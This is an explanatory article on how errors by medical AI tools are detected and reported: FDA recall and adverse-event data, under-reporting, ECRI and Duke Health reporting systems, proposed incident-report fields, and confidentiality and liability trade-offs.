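Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls to software problems. Few of their examples clearly concern what a model learned in training. Some devices could flip an image or open another patient's scan for comparison, and one displayed the wrong reference ranges by default. These faults are systemic, but retraining a model would not correct them. One recall concerned low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment and could more plausibly stem from training. A single device, whose faults included radiation dose errors, accounted for 27 recalls.

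Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale counted 182 recalls of 60 AI devices, Reuters reports. Of these, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. The researchers said this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The early recalls suggest that some faults were present when the devices went on sale.

However, the rapid growth of the market may exaggerate the difference. The FDA has now authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. Many of them are too new to have had a late recall, so early recalls will make up a large share of those recorded so far. A fairer comparison would follow AI devices and other devices for the same length of time after authorisation.

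### Few reports and few errors

With no reports for 655 of the 691 devices, one might conclude that most AI devices rarely make serious errors. That would follow only if staff noticed and reported most errors. If N is the number of uses, e the error rate, d the probability that someone notices an error and r the probability that they then report it, then:

expected number of reports = N × e × d × r

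Suppose two tools each handle 50,000 patients. The first makes errors on 1,000 of them, but staff notice only 100 of those errors and report 5. The second makes errors on 100 patients, and staff notice 50 of those errors and report 10. The second tool has twice as many reports as the first even though it made a tenth as many errors.

Even an absence of reports may be weak evidence that a tool is safe. If staff notice and report errors as rarely as they do with the first tool, only one error in 200 leads to a report. For the rule of three, 10,000 uses without a report then count as only 50, so the error rate could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%.

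Systematic errors may be especially easy to overlook. If a tool scores every bedside X-ray a little too low, no single score looks strange to staff. In the Duke University white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn that hospitals may not identify consistent errors introduced by AI. Patients and relatives often notice harm first, but they may not know that staff used an AI tool. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it without considering this something to report.

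Joyce and colleagues also note that near misses often outnumber events that harm patients. But in the Macquarie University study of 266 FDA reports, 16% involved harm and only 4% involved near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). The most likely explanation is that most near misses never reached the FDA.

Checking patient records directly can find errors that a channel for reporting serious harm would miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model that gave advice in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Clinicians may have corrected the bad advice in time, the system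 may have improved, or the harm may have been too mild to count as serious. A channel that accepts only serious adverse events might have received no reports about this system, even though it had given harmful advice.

The system also fully removed an existing risk in 118 of the 1,469 consultations. Even a complete count of harmful recommendations therefore can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

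Recalls offer another way to check whether few reports mean few errors. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event reports. Manufacturers may have found some of the defects before they affected patients, and the researchers may have been unable to link some reports to the right device. Still, a search for reports would have missed most of the recalled devices.

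Only 2.0% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had adverse events reported, compared with 7.1% of those cleared earlier, but this difference is poor evidence that newer AI is safer. When the researchers searched the database in November 2024, hospitals had used the newer devices for a few years at most, and some of the older ones for decades.

Even a few reports can raise concern if they describe the same failure. The database had only two reports on a platform that monitors heart and other vital signs, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Without waiting for a third report, investigators could check whether the two hospitals used the same version and settings.

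### Newer ways to report AI errors

The false apixaban entry from the clinic's note-taker would probably not appear in the FDA's database. Joyce and colleagues explain that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and that some aren't federally regulated at all. Even if the note-taker counted as a medical device, the manufacturer would have to report the error only if a repeat was likely to cause death or serious injury, because the pharmacist caught it before it harmed the patient.

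ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, has accepted reports on medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a route for suspected AI errors to its free, confidential reporting network, which also accepts near misses. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The pharmacist could report the apixaban entry and learn whether ECRI had found a cause.

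To support the expansion, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of responses, an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered AI note-takers more often than any other type of tool.

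That 35% were unsure suggests that even safety specialists often can't tell whether the tools around them make errors. The share of respondents who had encountered an error could be anywhere from 31% to 66%, depending on how many of the unsure respondents had encountered one without realising it. The survey can't provide an error rate, because respondents may have seen anything from a single error in thousands of notes to one every day.

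Hospitals are also changing their own reporting systems. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, issued guidance that counts systemic errors as patient safety events. The examples Joyce and colleagues cite from it are unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. Under this definition, staff could report that a tool misses more collapsed lungs than it did last year without tying the report to one patient.

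Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. A clinician who specialises in AI reviews each flagged report with the people responsible for the tool. They document the cause and severity, even when nobody was harmed. A separate register collects concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that does not fit how staff work.

Duke's dashboards show normalised problem counts for each tool and location, so a heavily used tool does not look dangerous merely because it produces more reports. Joyce and colleagues present no results on whether the flag has increased reporting or uncovered faults earlier. The flag also works only if someone knows or suspects that AI was involved.

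A registry depends less on individual reports. The American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating hospitals and sends each hospital an analysis of its results. Such a registry can include a tool's correct results as well as its errors, which makes it possible to calculate error rates. But if a tool misses 12% of collapsed lungs at every hospital, comparing the hospitals will not reveal a problem. The registry would also need results from human readers or another tool for comparison.

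### What a useful report contains

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every report on an AI incident include the product and its version, the intended use, the clinical setting, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, and the user's response. The report should also give the action that followed, the severity, the affected subgroup, any corrective action, any recurrence and, where possible, the number of uses. The AI Morbidity and Mortality form does not cover recurrence.

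"Recurrence" should be two separate fields, one for the same input and one for other patients. Here is how the hospital might complete the most useful parts of a report on the man whose collapsed lung the X-ray tool missed, with some invented details:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Version 3.2, installed on 4 May | Whether the misses began with an update |
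| Input | Bedside film from a portable machine, with the original file saved | Whether the hospital's software had cropped or altered the film |
| Output and settings | Score 0.41, alert threshold 0.50 | Whether a different threshold would have prevented the miss |
| User's response and outcome | Film stayed in its ordinary place, and a radiologist found the collapse four hours later | How much of the harm came from the delay |
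| Same input run again | Score 0.41 on five of five runs | Whether the error is repeatable |
| Similar patients | Not tested | Whether the error is systematic |
| Number of uses | 900 bedside films that month, 18 of them with a confirmed collapse | The miss rate, once staff have also counted the other misses |

The software version is especially important because two reports on the same product may concern different models. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone software updates. A fault that looks intermittent may therefore be present in one version and absent from the next.

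Even this report can't show whether the miss in the man's case was isolated, because nobody has checked for the same error in similar patients. Staff could do that next, using the procedure described earlier for the note-taker.

Complete reports are more informative when combined. Suppose four hospitals each report one missed collapsed lung, all four on bedside films, although only a fifth of the collapsed lungs at each hospital appear on such films. If the type of film made no difference, the probability of this would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The hospitals could reasonably suspect a common weakness, but patients who need a bedside film are often sicker, so a delay may harm them more and prompt staff to report it. To rule out this reporting bias, the hospitals would have to check a sample of collapsed lungs on both types of film, including cases that nobody reported.

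Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their wider set of safety controls in practice. They chose the studies behind it to illustrate their argument rather than searching systematically. There is no evidence yet that reports with these fields would uncover faults sooner or reduce harm, although several of the fields supply details that the FDA's reports often lack.

### Cost, confidentiality and liability

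One objection to longer reports is that busy staff won't complete them. A pharmacist who needs 20 minutes to describe a deleted drug entry may report the first one and ignore the next ten. The hospital would then get more detailed reports but undercount the errors. Joyce and colleagues recommend simple methods, such as a thumbs-down button for outputs that seem wrong. A button would produce many vague reports, but it could automatically save the draft, the version and the time. Staff would then need to add only what the software can't record, such as what the patient said.

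Investigating an error takes more work than reporting it, because someone has to rerun the case, find similar patients and ask the supplier for details of the model. Large hospital groups can employ specialists to do this, but Joyce and colleagues worry that hospitals with fewer resources will fall behind. A shared service would help because many small hospitals use the same products, so they wouldn't each have to investigate the same fault.

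Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with a useful report. The place and date of an event help to connect it with other events, but they also make the patient easier to identify, especially one with a rare condition. To rerun the apixaban case, an investigator needs a recording of the woman's voice or a transcript of her consultation. The clinic could keep these files and send only the results of the rerun, or re-enact the consultation with invented details. A scan is harder to replace because an artificial image may lack the feature that caused the error.

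Suppliers may also want to keep their instructions to the model and their test results from competitors. But an independent investigator could receive this information in confidence and publish only the affected version, the type of patient at risk and the remedy.

Liability gives both hospitals and manufacturers a reason to say little about AI errors. A hospital may fear that a frank report will help a patient sue it. A manufacturer that reports diligently may also appear more dangerous than a competitor that does not. Joyce and colleagues suggest legally protecting organisations that share information about AI errors, perhaps through a "safe harbour" rule that shields them from liability under stated conditions.

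Injured patients could reasonably object that such protection might hide the evidence they need. Ralph's attempt to question Acclarent before suing shows how hard it can already be to find out what a device did. A narrower rule could protect the report and the discussion around it but leave the original scans, logs and software records open to courts. Hospitals might still hesitate to report, because those records could be the most damaging ones.
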